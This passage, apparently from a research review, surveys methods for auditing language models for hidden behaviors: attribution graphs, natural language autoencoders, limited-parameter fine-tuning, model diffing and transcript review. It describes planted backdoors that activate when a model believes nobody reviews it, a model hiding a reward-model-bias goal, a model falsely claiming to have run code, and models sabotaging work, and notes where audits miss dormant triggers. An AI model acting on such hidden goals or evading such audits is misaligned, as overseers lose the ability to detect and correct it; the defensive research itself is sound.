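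Attribution was better at identifying the fields than at predicting answers. Without explanation training, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right fields from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, but the agent still had to work out the rule's exact thresholds.

The gain from attribution looks less impressive next to a simple program that uses no model internals. The program searches for decision trees that fit the ten examples and takes their majority vote, and it scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5. It has the advantage of assuming the correct form of rule, but its scores show that an auditor could get much of the benefit of attribution by analyzing the same examples better.

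Pando's task is also easier than finding a trojan, because every input includes all the fields that matter and the answers are fairly evenly split between yes and no. With a rare trigger, the ten examples would probably all show normal behavior, and the gradient would have to reveal a field absent from those examples.

### Explaining a behavior or discovering one

One reading of this evidence is that attribution helps explain a behavior once someone has elicited it. Both kinds of internal attribution require an output to explain, and Lindsey and colleagues chose outputs they knew to be suspicious. Automation doesn't remove this requirement. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates much of the manual work by grouping the features in a graph and having a language model describe each group. The system found groups responsible for a jailbreak that makes Llama 3.1 8B give harmful advice,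 but the analysis started from that jailbreak.

Explaining one odd response might lead an auditor to behaviors that nobody has seen. For example, an auditor who notices chocolate in a model's soup recipe and traces it to a feature for reward-model biases could ask what else a model with that goal would do, then test the model on poems and legal questions. This model's hidden goal was also active in ordinary conversations, so an attribution graph of an ordinary response might include it.

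Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) provide some evidence for this second route, although they are not an attribution method. In an NLA, one language model describes a target model's activations in words, and another reconstructs the activations from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA and no access to the training data won the hidden-objective game 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

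In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the NLA's descriptions of the response and found mentions of known reward-model biases. The NLA helped agents connect a visible habit to a hidden goal, but it didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found. When the researchers tried nine prompts themselves, the descriptions sometimes mentioned the biases even for generic questions such as "What is your hidden goal?"

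This success also depended partly on earlier work, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the NLA to a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already located a reward-model feature. The outputs of NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but never reward models.

The optimistic reading is much less plausible for a dormant trojan, because a trigger feature has no edges in the graph while it is inactive, whereas a goal that affects every conversation can leave evidence in an ordinary one. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would quite likely miss important safety problems, and that an auditor who finds nothing should be reassured very little.

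### Audits without the triggering prompt

Fine-tuning can test for a dormant behavior without its trigger. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a small share of a model's adjustable weights on examples of a suspected behavior. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context should learn to show it in all contexts faster than a model that doesn't.

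The researchers first planted five behaviors, such as leaving out safety warnings, that appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its responses. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from controls, but training 5% of the weights on examples without the trigger distinguished them for all five behaviors. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, though the researchers had selected models that showed their behavior clearly.

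The method also worked on a natural behavior. An earlier search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. After Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, the model showed the false-claim behavior 64% as strongly as after full training. The figure for the other two behaviors was 0%.

The auditor must still guess the behavior, much as someone using trigger inversion must test each target class. The result also doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

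An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can compare the two for clues about what to look for. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* isolates the main direction in which fine-tuning changed the weights, and separately amplifies the differences between the two models' next-word scores. Comparison with a clean model also helped the two SaTML entries that identified all four secret trojans.

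Reading many transcripts can be enough to detect a conspicuous behavior. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test in which an automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each of five models. Three of the models sabotaged work for Anthropic and two were benign. A human auditor identified all five correctly within two hours, without using attribution. The automated reports alone exposed only one saboteur, because averaging over thousands of conversations obscured the evidence against the other two. The auditor found that evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores for concerning behavior.
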